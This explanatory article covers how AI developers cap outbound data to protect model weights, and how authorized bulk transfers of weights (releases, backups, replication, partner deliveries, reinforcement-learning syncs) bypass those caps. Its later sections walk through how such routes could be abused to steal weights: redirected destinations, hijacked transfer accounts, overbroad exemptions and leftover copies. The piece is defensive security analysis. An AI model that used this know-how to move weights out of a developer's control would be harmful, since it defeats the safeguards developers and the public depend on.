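# Authorized bulk transfers of model weights and the limits on outbound data

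## Why egress limits leave room for bulk transfers

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. A large language model can have a trillion or more of them, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer stores the weights as files, and anyone who obtains a full copy can run the model independently, given suitable chips and software. AI developers therefore work hard to prevent theft of the weights. One of their newer defences is the egress limit, which caps how much data can leave in a given period from the systems that hold the weights. But developers also have to send full copies of the weights to other data centres quickly, and these transfers exceed the cap.

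### What a thief gains

Someone who steals model weights takes a copy that the developer cannot recall. A company can cancel a leaked password or close an abusive customer's account, but it cannot disable a file on someone else's hardware. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, says that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that some of a model's safeguards sit outside the weights, in software that screens requests and answers and in systems that monitor for misuse. A thief who runs the model on outside infrastructure escapes all of those safeguards.

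Developers respond by confining the weights to a weight enclave, an isolated group of systems allowed to hold them in usable form. The term comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states. The standard applies the term to the machines that need direct access to the weights for work such as training or answering users, and it puts a physical bandwidth limit on the enclave's boundary.

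### The arithmetic of a cap

A bandwidth limit would do little for most secrets, because most secrets are small. Weights are unusually large, and the time a thief needs grows with their size:

time to remove a full copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

A hypothetical developer has a model with 1 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in 2 bytes, so the weights occupy 2 terabytes (TB). The developer trains the model in one enclave, caps that enclave's outbound data at 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, and serves the model to customers from ten sites outside the enclave. A thief who has taken over every machine inside the enclave and uses the whole allowance needs 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 days to get the model out. Under the same cap, a 1 GB archive of emails would take about 15 minutes.

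Egress limits are attractive because they cap how much an attacker can steal, however the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) argues from information theory that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB from it by that channel. A defender can make this argument without first proving that the software inside is free of flaws.

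The cap gives the developer time to notice a theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) divides thefts by speed. A fast theft ends before any human can intervene, an intermediate one takes days or weeks and gives an incident team a chance to respond, and a slow one takes months or years, by which time the stolen model may have lost its value. Twenty days falls in the intermediate range. The cap is therefore about as useful as the developer's monitoring, since a theft that goes unnoticed for three weeks still succeeds.

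The 20-day figure assumes that the thief uses the whole daily allowance and doesn't compress the weights. A thief who must leave room for legitimate traffic, or who wants to stay inconspicuous, can use only part of the allowance; with a tenth of it, the theft takes 200 days. Compression shortens the theft by whatever factor it shrinks the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this effect and also finds that theft could become far easier if no egress limit exists. The period over which the developer counts outbound data matters too. A daily total of 100 GB averages about 1.2 megabytes (MB) a second, but a limiter that checks only the total would let the whole day's allowance out in 8 seconds over a fast link.

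### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt set out the case for such caps in February 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He did not claim to be the first to propose them, and said in a later comment on the piece that people had invented the idea independently many times. His contribution was to ask whether a developer could set the cap low enough to matter and still serve its customers.

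Answers to customers are also outbound data, so the cap cannot go below their total volume. Greenblatt guessed that over its whole life a developer's best model would emit, at most, a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights contain. If customers wanted far more output than that, he reasoned, the developer would do better to spend the money on training a stronger model. His main scheme for shrinking the output runs a weaker model, one whose theft the developer could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected data centre. The strong model writes an answer inside, and the data centre sends out only the information needed to correct the weak model's predictions. The outside copy of the weak model is then used to rebuild the full text. Words that the weak model would have predicted anyway add almost no data to the transmission.

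Greenblatt worked through an example in which a hypothetical future model of 100 TB writes a short book of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) for each of 8 billion people. Compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, those 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens would take up about 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size. In an experiment reported in the same post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token with small models, though Greenblatt thought 0.1 was unlikely without further measures.

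Greenblatt gave about a 25% probability that a developer could use the scheme fairly cheaply to ensure that nobody extracts the weights without defeating the data centre's physical security. He gave about 60% to a weaker claim, that serious effort on compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. These were his own guesses, and he wrote that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post. He later called the strategy "somewhat less compelling" because developers had begun to favour smaller models, although he also noted that the long internal reasoning of newer models need not leave the data centre.

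Later work gives some support to the compression half of the proposal. In their 2026 paper, Rinberg and colleagues used a language model with add-ons specialised by topic to compress chatbot conversations losslessly to about a tenth of their original size. Roy Rinberg's accompanying post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, assumes, roughly, that a large provider sends out 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. A cap equal to customer traffic would then delay a thief by one day, while tenfold compression would allow a lower cap and extend the delay to ten days. A reader replied with higher estimates, 1 to 10 TB for the weights and 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day, and Rinberg largely agreed. On either set of numbers, a cap of 100 GB a day would be tight for a site that answers the public. It is easier to imagine at an enclave that customers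 never reach directly, as in the 2 TB example.

### Anthropic's controls of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had implemented "preliminary" egress limits. They were one of more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside governments. Most of the other controls Anthropic singled out followed established practice elsewhere, but it called the egress limits more unusual and described them as "experimental" in its fuller report.

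The announcement describes a system that restricts the flow of data out of the environments where weights are stored and can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected "over time" to reach limits so low that removing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The announcement gives no rate, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate an equivalent of the 20 days.

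Anthropic also reported that introducing the controls had been "a forcing function to understand and govern" how data leaves its internal systems, and that this had helped its detection and response. A company cannot cap its outbound data until it knows every path that data takes, and by its own account Anthropic had to learn more about those paths as it introduced the controls. Anthropic's next steps for its security programme as a whole included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", but it did not say how many of those exceptions concerned egress.

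### Where the cap stops working

A developer's ordinary business requires some exceptions to egress limits. Once a model is ready, its developer has to copy it to an inference fleet, the servers that run the model for users, often at many sites. Backup stores, partners and other training sites may also need copies. Training sites often need a checkpoint, which is a saved state of a model in training. A checkpoint is usually larger than the weights alone because it includes the optimizer's data, the running figures that the training procedure keeps for each parameter.

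In the example, ten sites need 2 TB each. The cap slows the developer as much as it slows a thief, so sending the model takes 20 days for the first site and 200 days for all ten, with no allowance left for anything else. The developer could raise the cap enough to supply all ten sites in one day, but that takes 20 TB a day, and a thief could then remove a copy in 2.4 hours. It could instead leave the cap alone and open a separate, faster route for the shipments. Such a shipment is an authorized bulk transfer, which is a permitted movement of a whole model or checkpoint out of a weight enclave by a route exempt from the ordinary egress limit. A link of 100 gigabits a second carries 12.5 GB a second, so it can transfer 2 TB in 160 seconds.

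| Arrangement | Permitted rate | One copy, for the developer or a thief | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything under the cap | 100 GB a day | 20 days | 200 days |
| Cap raised to suit the fleet | 20 TB a day | 2.4 hours | 1 day |
| Separate exempt route | 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds | about 27 minutes |

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a small experiment that ran into the same conflict. It tested bandwidth limits as a way to show an outside inspector that a cluster of chips was answering queries and not training a new model. The experiment used two servers joined by a 100-gigabit link, with a proposed limit of 1 MB a second, or about 86 GB a day. Text queries averaged only around 10 kilobytes a second, but loading the model onto the chips before the first query broke the limit. The paper suggests judging traffic by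 its total over a longer period, making exceptions for rare bursts, or setting up a trusted process that lets approved weights through. It treats the problem as small and fixable, which may be right for its purpose, since an inspector looking for training can allow an occasional one-way load. Preventing theft requires stricter control, because a single outbound transfer of the weights is enough to steal the model.

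If an enclave has several outbound routes, the permitted rate in the formula is the sum of their rates. In the example, the capped routes contribute about 1.2 MB a second and the exempt route contributes 12,500 MB a second. Cutting the cap to 10 GB a day would lengthen a theft over the capped routes from 20 days to 200, but a theft over the exempt route would still take 160 seconds. Better compression of customer traffic would not help either, because it lets the developer tighten the cap on text while the weights still have to travel at close to full size.

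A cap therefore protects a model only if it covers every route out of the enclave, and a developer that serves the model from several places cannot cap them all. Both Greenblatt and the SL5 draft would move the weights on physical media, which keeps the transfer off the network but still sends a full copy out of the building. To steal the model through an exempt route, a thief would still have to gain control of the route or its destination. But a capped route limits the thief's bandwidth no matter how many machines or passwords he has taken, while the security of an exempt route relies on the developer's rules about who may start a transfer, what it may contain and where it may go.

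## Which transfers carry weights out of the enclave, and how large they are

A developer's rules have to cover the four kinds of transfer that regularly take a whole model out of a weight enclave: releases to inference fleets, checkpoint backups, replication between sites, and deliveries to partners. In most of these transfers, a job copies the files from a source store inside the enclave to a staging area, often a cloud storage bucket. A transfer service then sends them to a receiving store at the destination, where servers load the weights into accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Any of these places can still hold a copy after the transfer finishes.

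### Bytes per parameter

The size of a transfer depends on the number format of the weights and on whether the transfer includes the optimizer's data. The 2 TB model in the example uses BF16, which takes 2 bytes per parameter. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a test model of similar scale whose files took up 2,215 GB.

Many developers serve their models in smaller formats. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) puts the 8-bit version of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at about 1 TB. A speaker at an AI Engineer conference said a model of that scale takes up about 500 GB in a 4-bit format. Under the cap, a 4-bit copy of the example model would take 5 days to leave the enclave instead of 20.

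A full checkpoint takes up seven times as much space as the BF16 weights because it also includes a more precise copy of the weights and the optimizer's data. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, called mixed-precision training. The chips compute with BF16 weights, while the trainer keeps a 32-bit "master" copy and 32-bit optimizer data. Adam, a common optimizer, stores two running averages for each parameter: one of the gradient, which indicates how the parameter should change, and one of the gradient's square.

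| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

A developer can shrink a checkpoint from 14 TB to 12 TB by leaving out the BF16 weights, since rounding the master copy reproduces them. Papers on transferring weights often use "full checkpoint" to mean the BF16 weights alone, so a reviewer who is given a checkpoint size should ask what it includes.

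### Releases to inference fleets

A release starts when an engineer marks a finished model as ready, or when deployment software does so after the model passes its tests. A job converts the weights to the format used for serving and writes them to a release store. The transfer service copies the files to a store at each site, and the servers read them from there. In the last step, described in *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the weights move from a server's ordinary memory into GPU memory when the service starts, and they stay there unchanged while it runs. A developer may rent those GPUs in someone else's data centre, so the final copies can sit on hardware the developer doesn't physically control.

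The example's release moves 20 TB to ten sites, which is 200 times the daily cap, assuming each site fetches the model only once. Jiang and colleagues compared cloud storage, where every receiving machine downloaded the data separately across the boundary between clusters, with a relay, where one machine at the destination received the data and passed it to the others over local links. If each of the ten sites ran 50 copies of the model and every copy fetched its own weights from the enclave, a release would move 1,000 TB instead of 20.

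Releases may be weeks apart, but servers also need weights when they restart or when a site adds capacity. Moonshot's documentation for its *checkpoint engine*, software that updates the weights on running inference servers, describes a separate mode for servers that join late. Weights loaded in these cases must cross the enclave boundary unless the site has kept its own copy, which means storing a complete model on disk for as long as it serves customers.

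After a release, the developer in the example has weight files in the release store, the staging area and ten site stores, and every running server has the weights in memory. Sites often keep the previous version too, so they can switch back if the new one has problems.

### Checkpoint backups

A training run can represent months of work, so developers keep copies of the weights in more than one place. A RAND table of security controls for model weights recommends regular backups in secure locations. The training software writes checkpoints to storage inside the enclave at set intervals, and a backup service copies some of them to another site. A scheduler starts each backup, usually with nobody watching. The copies normally stay in storage at that site, and the weights return to accelerator memory only if the developer has to restore them.

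A daily off-site backup of the full 14 TB is 140 times the cap. Each backup would take about 19 minutes on a link of 100 gigabits a second, or the developer could spread it over the day at a steady 162 MB a second. Even a weekly backup averages 2 TB a day, which is 20 times the cap.

Backup systems that copy only what has changed since the last backup save little space for a model in training, because almost the whole checkpoint changes by the next day. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, tracked a 30-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning and found that more than 99.4% of its 32-bit master weights changed at each step. Adam's running averages change whenever a parameter receives a gradient, and Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of parameters received one at each step.

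A developer that keeps daily backups for a week has seven copies off site, totaling 98 TB, and a thief could extract a working model from any of them. Restoring a backup also creates a separate route out of the backup site, where the enclave's egress limit does not apply. That route can go unused for months between tests.

### Replication between sites

Developers copy models between sites to move a training run, to give a research team access, or to test a model on spare hardware. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, describes software that makes such copies automatically. For each training step to be evaluated, the software reserves an inference deployment, assigns GPUs to it and copies the checkpoint there from another region. A reviewer would want to know what happens to that copy when the evaluation ends.

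Jiang and colleagues sent their 2,215 GB model from one region of Amazon's cloud to another in 87.5 minutes. Eight machines each uploaded an eighth of the model, and eight machines in the receiving region each downloaded all of it, so the region took in about 17.7 TB for one model.

Training a single model at several sites needs far more traffic. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues confines each weight enclave to one physical facility, so two training sites are two enclaves, and anything they exchange crosses an enclave boundary. Sites that train together have to exchange gradients or accumulated changes to the weights. Miahi and Belilovsky put one set of 32-bit gradients for a 32-billion-parameter model at 128 GB. At the same 4 bytes per parameter, each site would have to send 4 TB in every exchange for the example's model.

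Their own method has each site train for several steps between exchanges and send only the larger changes. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the data from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB per site. If the same ratio held at 1 trillion parameters, each exchange would still take about 230 GB, more than two days of the example's allowance. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may be infeasible under their limits.

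### Deliveries to partners

A partner such as a cloud provider often downloads the weights itself. The developer puts them in a staging bucket and gives the partner's account read access, and the partner's software copies them to the partner's own storage. Once the developer has granted access, the partner decides when to download the files, how many times, and to which of its servers.

Cursor works this way with Fireworks AI, which runs inference for Cursor's training. Cursor uploads weights to a shared bucket, and Fireworks clusters in the United States and Europe each download them independently, with no connection to the training cluster. Baseten, another inference company, describes a similar service in *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts*. The customer's trainer uploads once, and Baseten says its delivery network distributes the data to separate clusters in under 40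 seconds.

Both examples come from reinforcement learning. Developers of closed models appear to have published little about how they deliver finished weights to cloud platforms. These deliveries would presumably be rarer and larger, at 2 TB per partner for each release in the example.

When a developer delivers weights to a partner, the traffic at the enclave boundary is a poor guide to the number of copies. The developer's meter records one upload of 2 TB whether the partner then makes two copies or two hundred. Only the partner's records can show how many copies were made and how long each one lasts.

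### Fresh weights during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning moves weights more often than any of these. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Developers often divide the work between trainers, which compute the adjustments, and inference workers, which produce the attempts. The workers need the new weights after each adjustment so that they don't produce attempts with an outdated model.

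Software starts these transfers, and nobody has to approve or even notice an individual update. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a program called the orchestrator passes new weights from the trainer to the inference servers. In the design from Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket*, the trainer uploads weights as soon as it finishes a step, and the inference side fetches them when it is ready.

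If trainers and inference workers share an enclave, weight transfers between them are not outbound traffic, and they can finish in seconds. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trainer that sends weights from its GPUs to those of the inference servers without a staging copy. Moonshot's release page for *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026) lists a time of about 20 seconds to update Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs. vLLM (2026), an open-source inference project, reports 7.53 seconds for the BF16 version of the same model on 48 servers. LMSYS compared several methods using the 8-bit version and found that the slowest, which went through disk storage, took several minutes, while the fastest took about 1.2 seconds.

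Transfers between sites take longer. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model with inference workers supplied by contributors around the world. Its distribution system, SHARDCAST, sent the weights through relay servers that accepted traffic only from known, active workers. Each 62 GB broadcast took 14 minutes on average, while a training step took about 22 minutes. The relays kept the last five versions of the model, and each relay could hold all five in full.

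| Source | What moved | Where | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 62 GB of weights | Around the world, through relays | 14 minutes |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2,215 GB of weights | Between two cloud regions | 87.5 minutes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Changes to 3–5% of the same weights | Between two cloud regions | 2.5 to 5 minutes |
| *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* | Kimi K2 | Across thousands of GPUs | About 20 seconds |
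| vLLM | Kimi K2 in BF16 | Across 48 servers | 7.53 seconds |
| LMSYS | Kimi K2 in 8-bit format, about 1 TB | From GPU to GPU | About 1.2 seconds |

Sending only the changes works much better for inference workers than for backups, because the workers need the BF16 weights and BF16 is too coarse to register most adjustments. Miahi and Belilovsky explain that an adjustment has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's value to change the BF16 number. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, but a typical reinforcement learning step moves it by about 0.000003. The master copy accumulates these small adjustments until they are large enough to change the BF16 value. In any one step, about 99% of the BF16 values stay the same.

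The trainer can therefore send only the changed values and their positions, and the workers get exactly the same weights as if they had received the whole model. Hu and colleagues calculate that an uncompressed update needs 6 bytes for each changed value, 2 for the value and 4 for its position. For a 671-billion-parameter model with 0.77% of its values changing, the update is about 31 GB, compared with 1,342 GB for the whole model. With compression, they expect about 3.2 bytes per changed value.

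The saving depends on the number format. In one run, 2.4% of values changed in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16), 0.6% in BF16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. Cursor reports that its updates for a 1.04-trillion-parameter model compress to "a handful of gigabytes".

Whether that fits under a cap depends on how often the trainer sends an update. Jiang and colleagues cite a Kimi K2 run in which generating the attempts took 12,202 seconds, or 87% of a step, which implies about six steps a day. The INTELLECT-2 run, with a far smaller model, completed about 65 steps a day. If 1% of the example's BF16 values change at each step, the traffic to one remote site is as follows.

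| What the trainer sends | One update | 6 updates a day | 65 updates a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 TB | 12 TB | 130 TB |
| Compressed changes | 32 GB | About 190 GB | About 2.1 TB |

Both totals for compressed changes exceed the 100 GB cap. If "a handful" means about 5 GB, updates as small as Cursor's could fit under the cap at six a day, but not at 65.

Some transfers still carry a complete copy of the weights. A worker can apply a set of changes only if it already has the previous version, so Jiang and colleagues have new or restarted workers get a full copy from another worker or from the trainer. Fireworks AI's *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong* describes sending a full snapshot at regular intervals, every 25 steps in its example. The company's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* puts the average update at about 2% of a full checkpoint, but the total reduction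 in data sent over 50 steps at about 94%. Two full snapshots and 48 updates would produce almost exactly that reduction.

At six steps a day, with a snapshot every 25 steps, the developer in the example would send a 2 TB snapshot about every four days. The snapshots would average 480 GB a day, more than twice the volume of the changes sent between them. Sending changes between snapshots greatly reduces the total, but the developer still needs a route that can carry the whole model.

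These systems also keep extra copies of the weights to work out what has changed. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) lists several that retain the previous weights or a full checkpoint, and proposes a method that avoids this. In Jiang and colleagues' system, the trainer's machines together hold a second copy of the weights in ordinary memory. A storage bucket that contains a full snapshot and the later changes deserves the same protection as the newest model, because anyone who can read it can reconstruct that model.

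### The inventory

In its table, RAND also recommends a central inventory of the models a developer has in production. A reviewer of bulk transfers needs a second list, with one line for each route by which those models leave the enclave. For the developer in the example, that list might look like this, with illustrative rates and intervals.

| Source | Destination | Identity used | Peak rate | Frequency and size | Owner |
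|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release store in the enclave | Model store at inference site 1 (sites 2 to 10 have their own lines) | Release service's account | 100 gigabits a second | Each release, about monthly: 2 TB | Head of inference |
| Training checkpoint store | Off-site backup store | Backup scheduler's account | 10 gigabits a second | Daily: 14 TB | Storage manager |
| Off-site backup store | Training enclave | Recovery account | 10 gigabits a second | Quarterly test, and after a failure: 14 TB | Storage manager |
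| Training checkpoint store | Enclave at a second training site | Replication service's certificate | 100 gigabits a second | On request, about monthly: 14 TB | Head of training systems |
| Trainer | Reinforcement learning workers at a remote site | Orchestrator's account | 10 gigabits a second | Six times a day: 32 GB. Every 25 steps: 2 TB | Head of reinforcement learning |
| Partner staging bucket | Partner's cloud account | Partner's read-only account | 10 gigabits a second | Each release: 2 TB | Partner engineering lead |

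The identity is the account, key or certificate under which the transfer runs. Anyone who controls it may be able to start the transfer, even if they have no official responsibility for it. Where files stop in a staging bucket, the transfers into and out of the bucket usually run under different identities, so each needs its own entry. The partner delivery above therefore needs another entry for the job that fills the bucket.

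The peak rate should be the most the route can carry, because an average understates the risk. The daily backup averages 162 MB a second, but its link can carry 1.25 GB a second, enough to move the BF16 weights in 27 minutes. The owner should be a named person who can explain why the route exists and has the authority to close it. These entries can later be the basis for the exception register, which adds an expiry date for each exempt route.

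A reviewer can check the list of transfers against the copies of the weights outside the enclave. Every store or server holding a copy should be listed as a destination. If one is not listed, its copy arrived by a route the developer has not recorded.

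## How an authorized transfer route becomes a theft route

A thief can get around the rules that protect an exempt route by changing the destination, taking over the account or software that runs the transfer, or waiting until the weights reach a less secure site. Theft takes less effort when the developer has made the exemption too broad or left a poorly protected copy in storage. A bandwidth alarm would miss most of these failures, which leave different traces in the developer's records.

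### A changed destination

A transfer service sends files to an address in its settings. If a thief changes that address, the service still reads the right files, under the right account, at the usual hour. In the example, a release to ten sites moves 20 TB. A thief who redirects one site's copy leaves that total unchanged, and the first sign of the theft is that the site doesn't receive its weights. A thief who adds an eleventh address raises the total to 22 TB, but every site gets its copy, so none reports a problem. The developer can catch both changes by checking each address against an approved list before the transfer starts.

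Payments have the same weakness. RAND (2024) cites a malicious package found in 2022 on PyPI, a public library of Python software. When a user copied a cryptocurrency address, the package replaced it with the attacker's, so a genuine payment would go to the wrong recipient. Thieves can also deceive the people who approve a transfer, as they did in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

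The main defence is destination pinning, which lets a transfer end only at named networks, accounts or machines. It helps only if the people and software that can edit a transfer job cannot also edit the list of permitted destinations.

### A transfer account used for another purpose

Scheduled transfers need an account that can run without a person present. The backup scheduler in the example must be able to read a 14 TB checkpoint every day and send it out of the enclave. Anyone who controls the scheduler's account can do the same, and the logs will contain only a valid login by an account with permission to move weights. A defender would have to notice that no backup was due, or that the account had read files that aren't part of the backup.

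Credentials of this kind often leak. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a code-hosting service, contain an unprotected password, key or similar secret. Under the two-party control that Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization, and the access expires automatically. One stolen employee account is therefore less likely to expose the weights. Unattended jobs need an equivalent rule, or a thief will target the jobs' accounts instead of employees' accounts. An approval gate, which blocks a transfer until named people or systems have authorized it, can provide that rule.

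### Transfer software that becomes the way out: MOVEit

A flaw in transfer software can let a thief take files without stealing an account. In May 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p began stealing files through MOVEit Transfer, a product from the American company Progress that organisations use to exchange files. *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, explains that the group exploited a previously unreported flaw to install a program on customers' servers that retrieved stored files on command. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* describes data leaving hundreds of MOVEit installations in transfers that no legitimate user had started.

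Progress Software describes its response in its *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing with American securities regulators. The chronology below adds details from CISA's advisory, SecurityWeek's reporting and a breach notice that one affected organisation's lawyers sent to the State of Maine.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | A security firm sees scanning that may be related to the flaw |
| 27 May | First known attacks, with data theft in some cases within minutes |
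| 28 May, evening | A customer calls Progress about unusual activity |
| 30 May | Progress warns all customers and takes its cloud version offline |
| 31 May | Progress releases a patch |
| 7 June | The FBI and CISA publish their advisory |
| 23 June | The organisation in the Maine notice discovers its breach |

On 27 May, customers who had installed every update were as exposed as those who had not, because no update fixed the flaw. Progress began to investigate after the call on 28 May, at least a day after the first known attacks. A day would be far too long for the weight developer, because even the slowest route in the example's inventory, at 10 gigabits a second, can carry 108 TB in that time, or 54 copies of the 2 TB model.

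The attackers had probably prepared well in advance. Kroll, a security consultancy, found signs that they may have experimented with the flaw for "quite some time". It also saw activity at several organisations seconds or minutes apart.

MOVEit was the third file-transfer product that the group had attacked. CISA lists campaigns against Accellion's devices in 2020 and 2021 and against Fortra's GoAnywhere servers in early 2023. The group claimed about 130 victims from GoAnywhere in ten days. Investigators identified no movement from the GoAnywhere servers into the victims' other systems. This suggests that the thieves took what they wanted from the servers alone, which already held the files and had a connection to the outside.

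After the GoAnywhere thefts, Cl0p spent several weeks sorting the stolen files and sending ransom notes to executives. A victim that had missed the theft would learn of it from the note, but someone who stole weights to run the model privately would have no reason to send one.

The advisory recommends an inventory of systems and data, strict limits on administrator rights, network monitoring and regular patching. These measures give attackers fewer openings and speed up the response, but none guarantees that a defender will stop a theft that takes minutes. Weight transfers are safer when they are designed on the assumption that the transfer software may fail. If the software carries only encrypted files and has no access to the key, a thief who controls it gets files that are unusable without the key. Deleting files promptly from the staging area also limits what a thief can take from a compromised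 server.

The attackers' program could create an administrator account under the name "Health Check Service", and CISA warned that such accounts would survive if a victim rebuilt the web server but kept its old database. A developer recovering from a similar attack would have to replace the software and also check every account that can start a transfer.

### A receiving end weaker than the sending end

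The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive attributed 84% of the known MOVEit victims to breaches at third-party vendors. Their own security, however good, did not protect the copies of their data that vendors held. The publication reported that the attackers directly compromised at least 100 of Progress's customers and used that access to steal data from at least 2,700 organisations. The thefts had exposed 93.3 million individual records by January 2024, by its count.

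A developer faces the same problem whenever weights arrive at a site with weaker controls than the enclave. The sender's records show the right file going to the right address on schedule. Only the receiving site can see if someone later reads the model store at an odd hour or sends out more data than the site's customers requested.

The enclave's cap does not protect the weights after they are delivered to another site. If that site caps outbound data at 1 TB a day, just enough for its customer answers, a thief who used the whole allowance would remove the 2 TB model in two days, compared with 20 days from inside the enclave. If the site has no cap, the time needed would depend on the speed of its internet link.

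RAND recommends that a developer's suppliers be as secure as the developer, starting at the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. But checking a supplier's policies does not prove what a particular machine is running on the day the weights arrive. One technical answer is attestation, in which a machine gives cryptographic proof of its hardware and software, and the developer can withhold the decryption key until the machine passes. Attestation gives less protection against a recipient who has legitimate access and chooses to leak the weights, as some have done.

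### An exemption wider than its purpose

In the example, the developer uses the exempt links to inference sites to deliver a new model about once a month, and the ten deliveries take about 27 minutes in total. If the developer leaves the links open for a whole 30-day month, that is 43,200 minutes. For more than 99.9% of that time the developer has no use for the exemption, but a thief who reaches a machine it covers could use it.

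An exemption can also cover too many machines, files or addresses. A firewall rule meant for the release service might apply to every server on the same network. An engineer might widen a rule to get an urgent delivery through and never narrow it. Emergency access can be similarly broad. Experts told RAND that even well-defended organisations may give some operations or legal staff "break glass" access, which can include every relevant encryption key.

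Microsoft provided a large example in 2023. It meant to share some data through an access token, a string that gives its holder permission to read specified files. According to RAND, the token covered more than Microsoft intended and publicly exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including passwords, keys and backups of employees' workstations. Anyone with the token could read the data without breaking Microsoft's encryption or stealing an account. 19 copies of the example's model would fit in 38 TB.

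A defender can find this failure before any theft by comparing what each rule permits with what its transfers have needed. During a theft, the signs would be traffic outside a delivery period or to an address that no delivery had used. The developer can base both checks on the exception register, which records each exempt route's purpose and expiry date. In 2025, Anthropic listed better metrics on the timely resolution of exceptions among its next steps, which suggests that it saw lingering exceptions as a problem worth measuring.

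### A copy left in staging or backup

Even a transfer that goes as planned can leave behind a copy that a thief later takes. RAND describes backups and researchers' copies that the security team has not adequately secured, as well as forgotten copies, such as checkpoints left over from training or a copy that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. Its precedents include Uber database backups, which attackers found in a less secure environment outside the company's main systems, and a laptop stolen from a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee, which held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

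In 2022, an attacker stole cloud backups from LastPass, which stores customers' passwords. According to RAND's short account, the attacker exploited a flaw in software on an employee's personal computer and installed a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. The attacker then used the employee's password to reach sensitive LastPass material. An inventory of backup stores would not list that computer, and a developer that traces only the machines holding weights would miss similar ones. The inventory also needs to include the people who can open each store and the devices they use.

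If a thief reads one of the example's seven off-site backups, the enclave's meter shows nothing unusual, because that copy left the enclave days earlier in an authorized transfer. The evidence would be in the backup store's access log, as a download or restoration that nobody ordered. If the inventory doesn't list the copy, it may be that nobody is collecting that log.

The simplest remedy is to make fewer copies and delete them sooner. Encryption helps protect backups that the developer must keep, as long as the keys are stored elsewhere and the people who manage the storage cannot retrieve the keys. Regularly comparing stored copies with the inventory can find forgotten ones.

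### Is this the easiest way to steal a model?

A thief has many alternatives to an authorized transfer route. RAND catalogued 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from phishing and unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and found evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of them. The catalogue has no separate entry for authorized transfers. Their failures fall under compromised credentials, supply-chain attacks and a category for bypassing the main security system, which includes configuration errors, less secure copies and alternative forms of access.

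RAND also scored how feasible each vector would be for attackers of different abilities, drawing on 32 expert interviews and later workshops. The scores don't show which complete route to the weights is easiest, because RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more attacks would be needed to reach them. RAND also generally assumed that the victim had the basic security of an average technology company. An exempt route with pinned destinations and two approvers could be much harder to exploit than the scores suggest, while one with a shared password could be about as easy as they suggest.

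The case for the exempt route is strongest at the last stage of a theft. Of the six attack vectors that Anthropic considered for its 2025 controls, four concern getting in, one concerns extending access and one concerns taking data out. An exempt route speeds up that last step. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* offers a simple formula for the value of that speed:

chance of finishing undetected = (1 − p)^T

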